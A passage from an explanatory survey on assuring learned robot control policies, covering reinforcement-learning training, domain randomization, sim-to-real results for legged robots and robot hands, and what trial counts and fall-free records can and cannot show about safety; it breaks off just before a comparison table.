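# Assurance of learned robot control policies: what trials, simulation, proof and field use can show

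## Learned control policies and the claims made about them

A control policy is the function that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands, many times a second. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote this function themselves, starting from equations of the robot's motion. In many recent humanoids, four-legged robots and robot hands, the policy is a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator or on recordings of people doing the task. The usual evidence that such a network works is a count of successful trials, where a trial is one run from a starting condition to a scored end.

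Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement, together with the evidence and argument behind that confidence. It is harder to get for a trained network than for a hand-written controller, because nobody has written down the rule the network follows. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) add that learned policies often do badly outside the conditions of their training, and that rewards and demonstrations, the usual ways of telling a robot what to do, come without guarantees.

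### What a policy receives and what it outputs

The Unitree G1 is a lightweight humanoid that appears in much recent research. It has 29 driven degrees of freedom (independent ways to move, usually one per joint). *SENTINEL* (2025) lists seven in each arm, six in each leg and three at the waist.

*UniLab* (2026), which describes software for training robots in simulation, specifies a walking policy for this robot. Every 0.02 seconds the network receives 98 numbers:

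- three from a gyroscope and three for the direction of "up" relative to the body;
- 29 joint angles, measured from a default pose, and 29 joint speeds;
- the 29 outputs of the previous step;
- three for the commanded velocity (forward, sideways, turning) and two for the phase of the left and right steps.

It outputs 29 numbers, one for each joint, and each number shifts that joint's target angle away from the default pose. A simpler controller then converts targets into motor torques. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the rule, which works like a spring with a damper:

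$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ is its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed stiffness and damping values. This inner loop runs faster than the network. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), the policy ran 50 times a second on the real G1, and the low-level interface ran 500 times a second.

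A robot hand uses the same arrangement. The Allegro hand has four fingers with four joints each, and *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2022) controlled those 16 joints with position commands 20 times a second. The policy may receive very little information about the object. In *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026), the policy had no view of the object it was turning. A camera tracked the object, but the researchers used the images only to score the run afterwards.

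### Why contact makes the motion hard to model

A humanoid has no fixed base, so its torso can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. Describing the robot's position therefore takes six numbers plus one for each joint, or 35 for a robot with 29 joints. The velocities take another 35, for a state of 70 numbers. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives this count and notes that some engineers store the torso's orientation as four linked numbers (a quaternion) instead of three, which brings the total to 71. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) follows that convention for a model with 26 joints, whose state has 33 position entries and 32 velocities, 65 in all.

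A state described by 70 numbers has too many combinations to test exhaustively. Even if each number is split into only two ranges, high and low, there are 2<sup>70</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>21</sup>. The inputs to the walking policy in *UniLab* omit seven of the 70 numbers, which give the torso's position, heading and linear velocity.

The size of the state is only part of the difficulty. Lee writes the robot's motion as

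$$M(q)\,\dot v + b(q,v) = S^{\mathsf T}\tau + \sum_c J_c(q)^{\mathsf T} F_c$$

This is Newton's law for a jointed body. Here $q$ is the vector of position coordinates, $v$ is the vector of velocities, $M$ is the inertia of the limbs, which changes as they extend, and $b$ combines gravity and the effects of speed. The vector $\tau$ contains the motor torques, $F_c$ is the force at contact point $c$, and $J_c$ relates that force to its effect on each coordinate. The matrix $S$ puts zeros in the six rows for the torso because no motor acts directly on the torso's position. Apart from the effect of gravity, the robot can change the motion of its centre of mass only by pushing on something.

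The ground cannot pull a foot down, and friction limits the sideways force to some fraction of the load on the foot, depending on the floor and the sole. Each time a foot lands, lifts or slips, different conditions apply and the equations change form. With four contact points under each foot, each either touching or not, there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible contact patterns, not counting differences in which points are sliding. *HybridMimic* (2026) keeps the problem manageable by allowing contact only at the two feet, but a robot carrying a box also has contacts at its hands.

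The same problem arises with robot hands. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) models an Allegro hand holding a cube, with 16 motor-driven joints for the hand and six coordinates without motors for the cube. The fingers can move the cube only by touching it. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, cites an example from the older theory of grasping in which a rod slides on rough ground and the contact equations have no consistent solution in some configurations and more than one in others. Simulators have to approximate in such cases, and a policy trained in a simulator learns from the approximation.

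### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the robot is in a state $s$, the policy chooses an action $a$, and a formula written by the designer gives a number, the reward $r$. When the policy is a neural network, the method is deep reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the average over many runs of the rewards added up along each run:

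$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that varies between runs. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below one, which makes later rewards count for less. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control* uses 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward or a penalty for falling over that is five seconds away counts for about 8% as much as an immediate one.

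In *UniLab*, the reward for walking on flat ground is largest when the robot moves at the commanded speed. Penalties apply when the torso tilts or sits at the wrong height, and when the policy's successive outputs differ sharply. A run ends early if the robot tips or sinks too far. The simulated scene contains no people, so none of these rules accounts for a person standing nearby.

Imitation learning needs no reward formula. People operate the robot remotely, or demonstrate the task in some other way, and training fits the network to reproduce the recorded commands from the recorded sensor readings. Abuelsamen, who surveyed 113 papers on learned manipulation with robot hands, found that demonstrations had overtaken simulators as the source of training data, with 22 of the 34 papers from 2025 using them. Imitation learning also optimizes an average, in this case the average mismatch between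 the network's commands and the recorded ones. A network can therefore match the recordings closely almost everywhere and still do something very wrong in a situation the demonstrators met once or never.

### Why a high average leaves the worst case open

An invented robot, with invented figures, can make these claims concrete. A humanoid lifts boxes from a pallet to a conveyor belt while people work beside it. Training could produce either of two policies. The careful policy scores 10 on every lift. The quick policy scores 11 on most lifts, but once in 1,000 lifts it swings the box into someone and scores −500. Training that maximizes the average score would produce the quick policy, because it averages 10.49.

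If the designer raises the penalty to −1,000, the quick policy averages 9.99 and scores lower than the alternative. But if its accident happens only once in 100,000 lifts, its average rises to 10.99 and it scores higher again. For any fixed penalty, a rare enough accident still leaves the quick policy with the higher average. An accident that never occurs during training has no effect on the training reward, whatever its penalty.

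An average score can show that bad outcomes are no more common than a certain rate. If no lift can score above 11 and the true average is 10.49, at most about one lift in 1,000 can score −500, since a larger share would pull the average below 10.49. This bound on the rate holds only for the conditions over which the average was taken, and it does not rule out a much worse outcome that occurs more rarely.

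An average over real trials can leave out how much the results varied. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) ran several policies on a physical Allegro hand, ten trials each, and counted how many times in a row the hand turned a cube to its target before dropping it. Two of the policies had the same mean, 2.1, but one ranged from zero to eight and the other from zero to four.

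### Three claims about the box-lifting robot

People who say that a robot "works" may mean quite different things, and each needs its own evidence.

**"In 200 test lifts, the robot placed 194 boxes on the belt."** This is an average success rate of 97% under test conditions. It applies to those boxes, that floor and that scoring rule. It is also an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance variation in the sample. Scoring rules differ between papers. Abuelsamen found one paper that counts a grasp as successful when the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another that requires half a second in simulation. Only 70 of the 113 papers state how many trials were used to calculate a reported rate.

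**"In use, the robot drops a box less than once in 10,000 hours."** This claim gives a failure rate per hour. To convert a success rate per lift into an hourly failure rate, we need to know how often the robot lifts a box. At 60 lifts an hour, a 97% success rate means 1.8 failed lifts an hour. One failure in 10,000 hours would be one in 600,000 lifts, a success rate of about 99.9998%. This conversion assumes that lifts in the warehouse resemble lifts in the test, and it leaves out failures between lifts, such as a fall while walking back to the pallet.

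An hourly failure rate can be used to calculate reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. If the rate is constant at one failure in 10,000 hours, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year has about an 82% chance of a year without failure. A fleet of 100 such robots would have about 20 failures a year on average.

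**"The robot's hands never move faster than 0.25 metres a second while a person is within one metre."** This claim covers every moment of every run from every permitted starting state, rather than giving a rate. Manganaris and colleagues describe the formal languages engineers use to write such requirements. Temporal logic, for example, has an "always" operator, which requires a condition to hold now and at all later times. Even a million lifts without a violation would not prove the claim, because a single later violation would refute it. The claim also assumes, among other things, that the sensors detect the person and that the motors respond as the model predicts.

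None of these claims can stand in for another. A very low failure rate does not show that failures never happen. A proof that the robot keeps to its speed limits leaves its success rate unknown, because a robot that stays switched off also keeps to them without lifting any boxes. A 97% success rate over 200 lifts is almost no evidence of whether serious accidents happen once a month or once a century, because 200 lifts take little more than three hours.

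### When the conditions change

All three claims depend on the robot's operating conditions, which are the range of places, objects, people and disturbances it is intended to deal with. For the box-lifting robot, they might be closed cardboard boxes of 5 to 15 kilograms, a dry level floor, and trained adults moving within reach of its arms. Without a written record of these conditions, no one can tell whether a test covered them.

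Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Examples include a wet box, a box whose contents slide, and a new colleague who reaches across the belt. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control* measured the effect in simulation, using a policy that had to follow recorded human movements. The policy completed 87.14% of the movements in the training collection but 51.46% of those in a different one. The completion rates of two other controllers in the same comparison fell by about 39 and 41 percentage points. Unfamiliarity probably does not explain the whole drop, because the second collection concentrates on vigorous leg movements and much of it comes from online video, with less accurate poses. The cause makes little difference for assurance, since a user who relied on the first figure would have overestimated the policy's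 performance on the second collection either way.

A policy's own actions can also cause a shift. If it grips a box slightly off centre, the box hangs at an angle that the training data may not contain. The next command is then more likely to be poor, and errors can build up. Policies trained only on skilled demonstrations are especially prone to this, because skilled people seldom get into such positions and so seldom show how to recover.

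### Failing the task and causing harm

If a trial counts as a success whenever the robot puts the box on the belt, the success rate does not measure whether anybody got hurt. A trial in which the robot's elbow strikes a worker on the way to the belt is still a success, while one in which the robot cannot get a grip, sets the box down and waits is a failure, even though nobody is worse off.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish robustness from safety in their survey of learning robots. Robustness means maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes, and safety means keeping risks within stated limits. Improving one can worsen the other. For example, a robot that stops whenever it is unsure will finish fewer lifts. Stopping can also cause harm, because a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. If it cuts the power while holding a 15-kilogram box,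 it will fall, possibly towards the person it stopped for. A useful test record therefore reports task performance and harm separately, and the requirement for harm is normally far stricter than the requirement for the task.

### Kinds of evidence

Hardware trials estimate average performance under the test conditions. Simulation allows many more trials, but they test a simulated robot. A deliberate search for failures can disprove a claim that something never happens by finding one counterexample, but finding none does not prove the claim. A mathematical proof can cover every state in a specified set, but it applies to the real robot only as far as the model does. Such proofs often use a certificate, which is a function whose checked properties show that the system stays safe or stable. A safety filter checks commands while the robot runs and changes those that would lead to an unsafe state.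 Field records give the number of failures per hour of actual use. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions.

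## Walking robots trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers seldom train walking policies directly on the real robot. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) listed the difficulties: the method needs many attempts, the results depend heavily on its settings, and long trial and error can damage a legged robot. They developed an algorithm that needs fewer attempts and used it on a real four-legged robot, Minitaur. In the studies described below, engineers instead trained the policy in a simulator, then copied the finished network to the robot and left it unchanged.

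### Thousands of robots in one simulator

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a single graphics processor to simulate 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog with 12 motor-driven joints. Every copy ran the same policy on its own stretch of ground. After every 24 steps, or 0.48 seconds of simulated time, the program pooled the 98,304 steps from all the copies and updated the network. It made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes, using 12 minutes of simulated time from each copy, or 34 days in total. *UniTracker* (2025) ran 8,192 copies to train a humanoid policy.

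The terrain gets more difficult as the policy improves. In the set-up of Rudin and colleagues, a robot that crosses its patch starts its next run on a more difficult one, and a robot that covers less than half the commanded distance goes back to an easier one. The height of the steps in the terrain increases from 5 to 20 cm. A run ends when the robot's body touches the ground, or after 20 seconds at most, so a fault that takes minutes to develop, such as an overheating motor, never appears in this kind of training.

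### The policy update

During training, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each joint, and the program draws the joint's command at random from that curve, so that the copies try slightly different movements. A second network, the critic, predicts the total future reward from each state. A command's advantage, written $A$, is positive if the rewards that follow it are higher than the critic predicted and negative if they are lower. A policy-gradient method adjusts the first network so that commands with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

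Large adjustments are risky, because the data came from the old policy and may tell us little about a very different one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this by comparing the probability of each command under the new and old policies:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

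Training raises $L$. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. *Track-and-Complete* (2026), which trains humanoids to do backflips and handstands, sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

If a command has an advantage of 2, making it more likely raises its score until the ratio reaches 1.2 and the score reaches 2.4. Further increases in the ratio add nothing. If a command has an advantage of −2, making it less likely raises its score until the ratio falls to 0.8. Because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped scores, changes in the wrong direction are penalized in full. An update that makes the second command 1.5 times as likely gives it a score of −3 instead of the clipped −2.4.

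Clipping discourages large changes to the policy in a single update, but the policy can still change completely over 1,500 updates. Clipping also doesn't limit how hard the robot pushes or how fast it moves.

### What the reward counts

Rudin and colleagues added up nine reward terms. The main one is $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the difference, in metres a second, between the commanded and actual horizontal velocity. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0.37 for an error of half a metre a second. Other terms penalize bouncing, rocking, high torques, abrupt commands, and knees or shins that hit something. The listed weight for those collisions is 0.001, against 1 for matching the velocity, so a perfect match at one step offsets the penalty for a thousand collisions. A blow to the robot's body matters far more, because it ends the run and the robot earns no further reward.

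Designers balance rewards and penalties by experiment. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used ten reward terms to train the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot from Unitree. When all the penalties were at full strength from the start, the robot learned to stand still, because the penalties for moving its joints outweighed the reward for walking. The researchers therefore began with very small penalties and increased them on a fixed schedule.

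### Randomized physics

No simulator matches a particular robot on a particular floor. Domain randomization therefore varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training, so that the policy has to tolerate a range of values that should include the real ones. Kumar and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5, the load on the robot's back from 0 to 6 kg, and motor strength by 10% either way. Rudin and colleagues also pushed each simulated robot every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to one metre a second in each horizontal direction.

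Training still maximizes an average, which is now also taken over all these random draws. A rare combination, such as a heavy load with weak motors on a slippery slope, therefore has little influence on the result.

Randomizing some quantities also does not correct other errors in the simulator. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) at first modelled stairs as a grid of heights, which cannot represent a vertical face, so the simulated steps sloped slightly. The trained policy exploited this slope and did badly on real stairs. The researchers then rebuilt the simulated stairs out of boxes.

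### Teacher and student

A simulator holds exact values for the friction under each foot and the shape of the ground. A real robot has no sensor for most of this. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, tried to train a policy for rough ground directly on the signals that ANYmal does have, and it failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time. They then divided the work in two, a method called teacher-student training:

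1. A teacher policy trains by reinforcement learning in the simulator. Besides the ordinary sensor readings, it receives the terrain height around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside pushes.
2. A student policy receives only a recent history of the robot's own readings. It trains to reproduce the teacher's commands, and also the teacher's internal summary of the terrain, which it has to infer from how the legs have been moving.

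In the second stage, the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher supplies the right command for every state the student reaches. The training data therefore include the student's own mistakes and how to recover from them, which helps limit the build-up of errors described earlier for policies trained on skilled demonstrations.

Some groups test the student policy in a second simulator before running it on hardware. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, ran their policies in a more accurate simulator from the robot's manufacturer and discarded the unsafe ones. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) also evaluated its humanoid policies in a second simulator, citing a large gap between the training simulator and the real world.

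### Four-legged robots, 2019 to 2022

The motors were the first obstacle, because ANYmal's joints contain springs and several layers of software that make the torque lag behind the command in a way that is hard to model with equations. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, recorded the moving joints for less than four minutes and trained a small network to predict the torque. On recordings held back from training, its average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed perfect motors. They put this network into the simulator and trained walking policies with trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO. When they instead trained policies with the perfect-motor model, or with a hand-built model they had tuned for more than a week, the real robot fell before completing a step.

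With the learned motor model, ANYmal followed joystick commands for five minutes without a failure. In a 30-second test with 15 random commands, its average velocity error was 0.143 metres a second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing hand-designed controller. A separate policy reached 1.5 metres a second, beating the robot's previous record of 1.2.

A revised version of a third policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions in the test, one of them almost upside down. The first attempt on hardware had worked, but Hwangbo and colleagues then raised the success rate to 100% by relaxing the limits on joint speed. They spent about a week on this policy, partly because dangers such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs were difficult to express in a reward.

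Lee and colleagues tested a learned policy outdoors on the robot ANYmal in 2020. The policy used no camera and had trained only on rigid ground, but the robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. The hand-designed controller they compared it with failed often in mud and among loose branches. They also tested both controllers on indoor steps, with ten trials at each height. With a 10-kilogram load that the simulator had never included, the learned policy climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the hand-designed controller climbed none. The learned policy also controlled two robots in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and completed four 60-minute missions without a failure.

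Kumar and colleagues replaced the student with a separate adaptation network. Ten times a second, this network turns the last half second of motion into eight numbers that represent the load, the friction and similar unknowns. The walking policy runs 100 times a second, using the latest eight numbers. In 3,000 simulated runs, with conditions drawn from a slightly wider range than in training, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for domain randomization alone and 76.2% for a policy given the true conditions.

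Each indoor result for a method on the real A1 comes from five trials, or from two if the method failed so badly that more would have risked damaging the robot. The manufacturer's controller, used for comparison, could not cross uneven foam. Outdoors, the learned policy had no failures on sand, mud or tall grass. It succeeded in 70% of trials down the steps of a hiking trail and in 80% across piles of cement and pebbles. Kumar and colleagues traced some of the failures to the robot's lack of vision, for instance when it dropped suddenly while going downstairs.

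Rudin and colleagues trained their policy quickly, but their hardware test was much more limited. In simulation, the policy climbed 20 cm steps in nearly every run. The real ANYmal also went up and down stairs, but the researchers did not report how many attempts it made. They cut its top speed to 0.6 metres a second because errors in its terrain map made it less robust than in simulation. They said they aimed for short training time rather than the most dependable policy.

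Miki and colleagues added terrain heights, measured by lidar or cameras, to the student policy's inputs. The simulator corrupted these heights during training, and in one training run in ten it added so much noise that they were useless. The student therefore had to learn when to rely on joint and body-motion measurements instead. When the researchers covered the lidar or cameras on the real robot, it bumped into the first stair, then lifted its feet higher and climbed.

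In ten trials at each of several step heights, the policy was reliable up to 30.5 cm. On Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, ANYmal completed a 2.2 km hiking loop with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes without falling. A hiking planner estimates 76 minutes for people. The robot stopped only to have its batteries replaced and a detached foot covering put back. In the Subterranean Challenge, four robots with the same policy covered more than 1,700 metres without falling.

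### Humanoids from 2023 onwards

A humanoid stands on a smaller base than a four-legged robot and falls from higher up. Radosavovic and colleagues tested a learned controller on Digit, a humanoid that is 1.6 metres tall and weighs 45 kg. It walked on pavements, running tracks and grass during a week of full-day outdoor tests, with no overhead support, and the team saw no falls. They didn't report how many hours or how far it walked that week. They compared the learned controller with the manufacturer's in simulation, with ten runs on each type of terrain. Both controllers coped well with slopes, and the learned one did better on steps and loose planks. The team repeated the step test on the real robot, but not the plank test, for fear of damaging it. A later study with the same robot, *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024), reports walking more than four miles of hiking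 trails, again without vision.

Much of the humanoid work of 2025 and 2026 concerns motion tracking. The designer supplies a recording of a person moving, fitted to the robot's proportions, and the reward depends on how closely the robot follows it. One policy can then walk, crouch, dance or kick. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 kept or regained its balance when people pushed and dragged it by hand during motion tracking. The robot could also squat on a soft mattress, which the training had not included, but the paper concludes that stable walking there would need further training.

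The hardware tests in this work often cover less than the simulated ones. In *BeyondMimic* (2025), a simulated G1 followed walking recordings of about three minutes each from start to finish. The real robot performed two extracts from one of them, 33 and 5.5 seconds long, and none of another. For getting up off the ground, the researchers either gave the robot an extra lidar-based position estimate or removed the inputs that depend on estimating its own state. Results for walking therefore do not automatically carry over to getting up, since the two may rely on different inputs. (Recovery policies return later as a form of protection while the robot runs.)

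What counts as success also varies:

- In *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026), the G1 completed 120 of 125 hardware trials, or 96%. A failure could be a fall, a safety shutdown or an unrecoverable loss of tracking, so at most five trials ended in a fall.
- In *PHUMA* (2025), the simulated success rate uses a tolerance of 0.15 metres in place of the customary 0.5. On the real robot, the researchers had no equipment to measure its position in the room, so they compared only its posture and joint movements with the recording. A robot that drifted towards a wall would have scored the same.
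- *Track-and-Complete* gives separate figures for staying up and for completing the task, so a robot that stays on its feet but misses the ball does not count as a success.
- In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), the G1 stayed attached to an overhead frame throughout. Such a frame can also hide falls, unless someone counts each time it takes the robot's weight.

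Speeds have risen too. Hwangbo and colleagues reported 1.5 metres a second, averaged over at least three gait cycles. The four-legged robot in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reaches up to 6 metres a second, but this is an instantaneous peak as it drops off an obstacle, so the two figures are not directly comparable. At 6 metres a second, a robot has 16 times the kinetic energy of one with the same mass moving at 1.5. Success rates and tracking errors do not measure that difference, which matters greatly for the safety of anyone the robot might hit.

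### Why walking transferred so well

Lee and colleagues' policy walked through mud, snow and crumbling ground, although its training had included none of them. There was good reason to expect worse, because simulators model such terrain poorly, and Lee and colleagues acknowledged that this could have been seen as a basic limit on training in simulation.

Several things probably explain it. The robot's rigid parts follow well-known equations. Its motors do not, but Hwangbo and colleagues showed that their behavior can be measured in minutes. The ground's unknown properties also affect the robot in only a few ways, by making a foot stop early, sink or slide, and the joint sensors register this at once. The policy does not need to distinguish snow from sand. Kumar and colleagues make this point about their eight numbers, which need not be physically correct as long as they lead to the right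 movement.

A walking robot can also recover from small errors. The gait that Lee and colleagues used repeats 1.25 times a second, so another pair of feet lands every 0.4 seconds and can correct a poor step. Random pushes and rough terrain in the simulator give the policy a great deal of practice at making these corrections. However, this explains success only when a quick next step can correct the disturbance, which is not the case at the edge of a drop.

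### How little a walk without falls can show

If falls happen at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre or per hour, the chance of seeing none over a distance or time $d$ is $e^{-\lambda d}$. The table applies this formula to some of the records above, using invented fall rates that would be unacceptable in most workplaces.

| Record without a fall | Invented true rate | Chance of no falls |
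|---|---|---|
| Miki and colleagues, 2.2 km hike | one per 10 km | 80% |
| Miki and colleagues, 1.7 km underground | one per 10 km | 84% |
| Lee and colleagues, at most 8 robot-hours in competition | one per 20 hours | 67% |
| Radosavovic and colleagues, one week, assuming 56 hours of walking | one per 200 hours | 76% |

The last row is based on the generous assumption that Digit walked eight hours a day for seven days. Even so, a robot that falls on average once every 200 hours would have about a three-in-four chance of completing such a week without falling. Working 2,000 hours a year, it would fall about ten times annually, and a fleet of 100 would fall about 1,000 times.

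The demonstrations rule out very bad performance. A robot that fell every 200 metres on average would have had almost no chance of finishing the Etzel loop upright. This was a notable result for a learned walking controller in 2022, but an employer would need a much stronger claim.

The arithmetic also assumes that the robot will continue to operate under the same conditions as in the test. The policy from Lee and colleagues ran four competition missions without a failure. Two years later, Miki and colleagues used it as their comparison controller. It got stuck on all three obstacles on their course, and they had to lift and push the robot so that it could continue.

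People also affect the record by choosing the route, deciding which version of the policy to take outside, and often steering. Lee and colleagues wrote of their controller, "If the machine is commanded to walk off a cliff, it will." Miki and colleagues warned that even with vision their robot might step off a narrow edge, because the policy acts as if the ground continues where the sensors cannot detect it.

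## Robot hands trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers train robot hands in much the same way as walking robots, with PPO, thousands of simulated copies and domain randomization, but the real hands in the studies below failed far more often. A walking robot can usually correct a badly placed foot with its next step, whereas a hand that loses its grip rarely gets another chance because the object falls.

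### Why turning an object in the hand is hard

In-hand reorientation means turning an object to a chosen orientation without putting it down. A robot that picks up a screwdriver needs this skill to point the tip at the screw. Some fingers have to let go and take hold elsewhere while the others keep the object from falling.

Contact is harder to simulate for a robot's hand than for its feet. A grasp involves many lasting contacts at once, nearly all of them close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Abuelsamen cites tests under such conditions in which several common methods of calculating contact forces produced false jamming forces or failed to converge. But for a four-legged robot on flat ground, the choice of method hardly affected the speed.

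The fingers also hide the object from the cameras. Turning an object is harder when the palm faces down, because the object can't rest on the palm and the hand must support its weight throughout the turn. In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) used a downward-facing hand that received 12 commands a second. They suspect this was too slow to prevent some drops, since a hand can lose control of an object in a fraction of a second.

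### OpenAI's block, 2018

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. They trained it entirely in a simulator. At each step the reward was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target orientation, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block.

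The researchers chose the randomization ranges by hand, varying the size of the block by up to 5% either way, the masses by up to 50% and the friction by up to 30%. They also added delays, random pushes and moments when the tracking system lost a marker. With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice, or 50 hours of computing, to do as well as it did after three years in a simulator without randomization.

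The network had a memory, which let it adjust to the particular block and hand during a run. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could predict from its contents with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A policy without memory did much worse on the real hand.

In each trial, the hand received a new target as soon as the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the current one. The trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran ten trials of each policy on the real hand:

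- With a motion-capture system tracking the block, the median was 13 targets in a row, and single trials ranged from 1 to 50.
- With ordinary cameras, the median was 11.5.
- With one wrist joint locked, it was 28.5.
- With a policy trained without any randomization, it was 0.

In simulation, the policy that scored 13 had a median of 50, the maximum.

In the ten motion-capture trials with a free wrist, the hand reached 188 targets. Nine trials ended in failure and the other stopped at the limit of 50 targets, so the estimated success rate for a single turn is about 95%.

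The hand most often dropped the block while tilting the wrist down. Sometimes an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. After further training with an eight-sided prism, the hand managed a median of 5 turns in a row with that shape. With a sphere, it never managed more than a few. When the policy relied on cameras, it helped to use a white background and wipe the block between trials, so both are among the conditions under which the result holds.

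### The Rubik's cube, 2019

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an improved version of the same hand for a harder task, solving a Rubik's Cube, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A standard program worked out the moves to solve the puzzle, and the neural network had to carry them out.

A Rubik's cube has many small parts that rub and catch, and the researchers made no attempt to match its physics exactly. Instead, they let the training program choose the randomization ranges, a method they called automatic domain randomization:

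1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The program picks one parameter, such as friction, and sets it to the upper or lower limit of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
3. If the policy does well enough there on average, the program widens the range at that end. If the policy does badly, the program narrows it.

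The researchers measured the overall amount of randomization as the average logarithm of the widths of the ranges:

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^{\text{high}} - \phi_i^{\text{low}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\phi_i^{\text{low}}$ and $\phi_i^{\text{high}}$ are the limits for parameter $i$. A range of width 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a narrower one lowers it. The best policy for the block task reached 0.393. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges could handle a value of at most −0.348, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide on average.

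Wide ranges do not show that the policy can handle every combination of values within them. The program tests one parameter at its limit at a time, so it reveals little about what happens when several are extreme together. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), who later used the same method in *DeXtreme*, also warn that it ignores how the parameters interact.

The Rubik's cube test consisted of ten trials, all with the same scramble. The scramble required 26 quarter-turns of a face, as many as the hardest positions need, and 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 steps. The researchers had the hand scramble a solved cube because this is about as difficult as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up.

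The best policy completed all 43 steps in two of the ten trials and at least 22 steps in six. Its median was 22 steps. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the policy got the angles from cameras instead, it reached 22 steps in two trials and never completed all 43.

To complete long sequences reliably, a robot hand needs a very low failure rate at each step. If each step succeeded 96% of the time, independently of the others, the hand would complete a 43-step sequence only about 17% of the time. To complete 99% of such sequences, it could fail on only about one step in 4,300.

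The steps are not really independent, however. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy was most likely to fail during the first few flips, before its memory held much information about the cube. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and flip times later settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers disabled a joint partway through a run, failures rose sharply and then became less frequent as the policy adjusted. A robot that picks up a new object every minute may spend most of its time in this early stage. A failure rate averaged over long runs with one object would then be too low for that robot.

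### Good simulated scores and poor real ones

Akkaya and colleagues also put the unchanged 2018 policy back on the real hand. Since the first tests, they had rerouted cables, added rubber to the fingertips and rebuilt the cage around the hand. The policy's median on the block task fell from 13 to 2. They think changes to the equipment were the likely cause. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already noticed that repairs often changed the robot. A test result for a robot hand therefore may not remain valid after an upgrade or even a repair.

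The table compares this policy with three others on the block task. Each of the four was tested in 500 simulated trials and ten real ones. The numbers are counts of targets reached in a row, up to 50.

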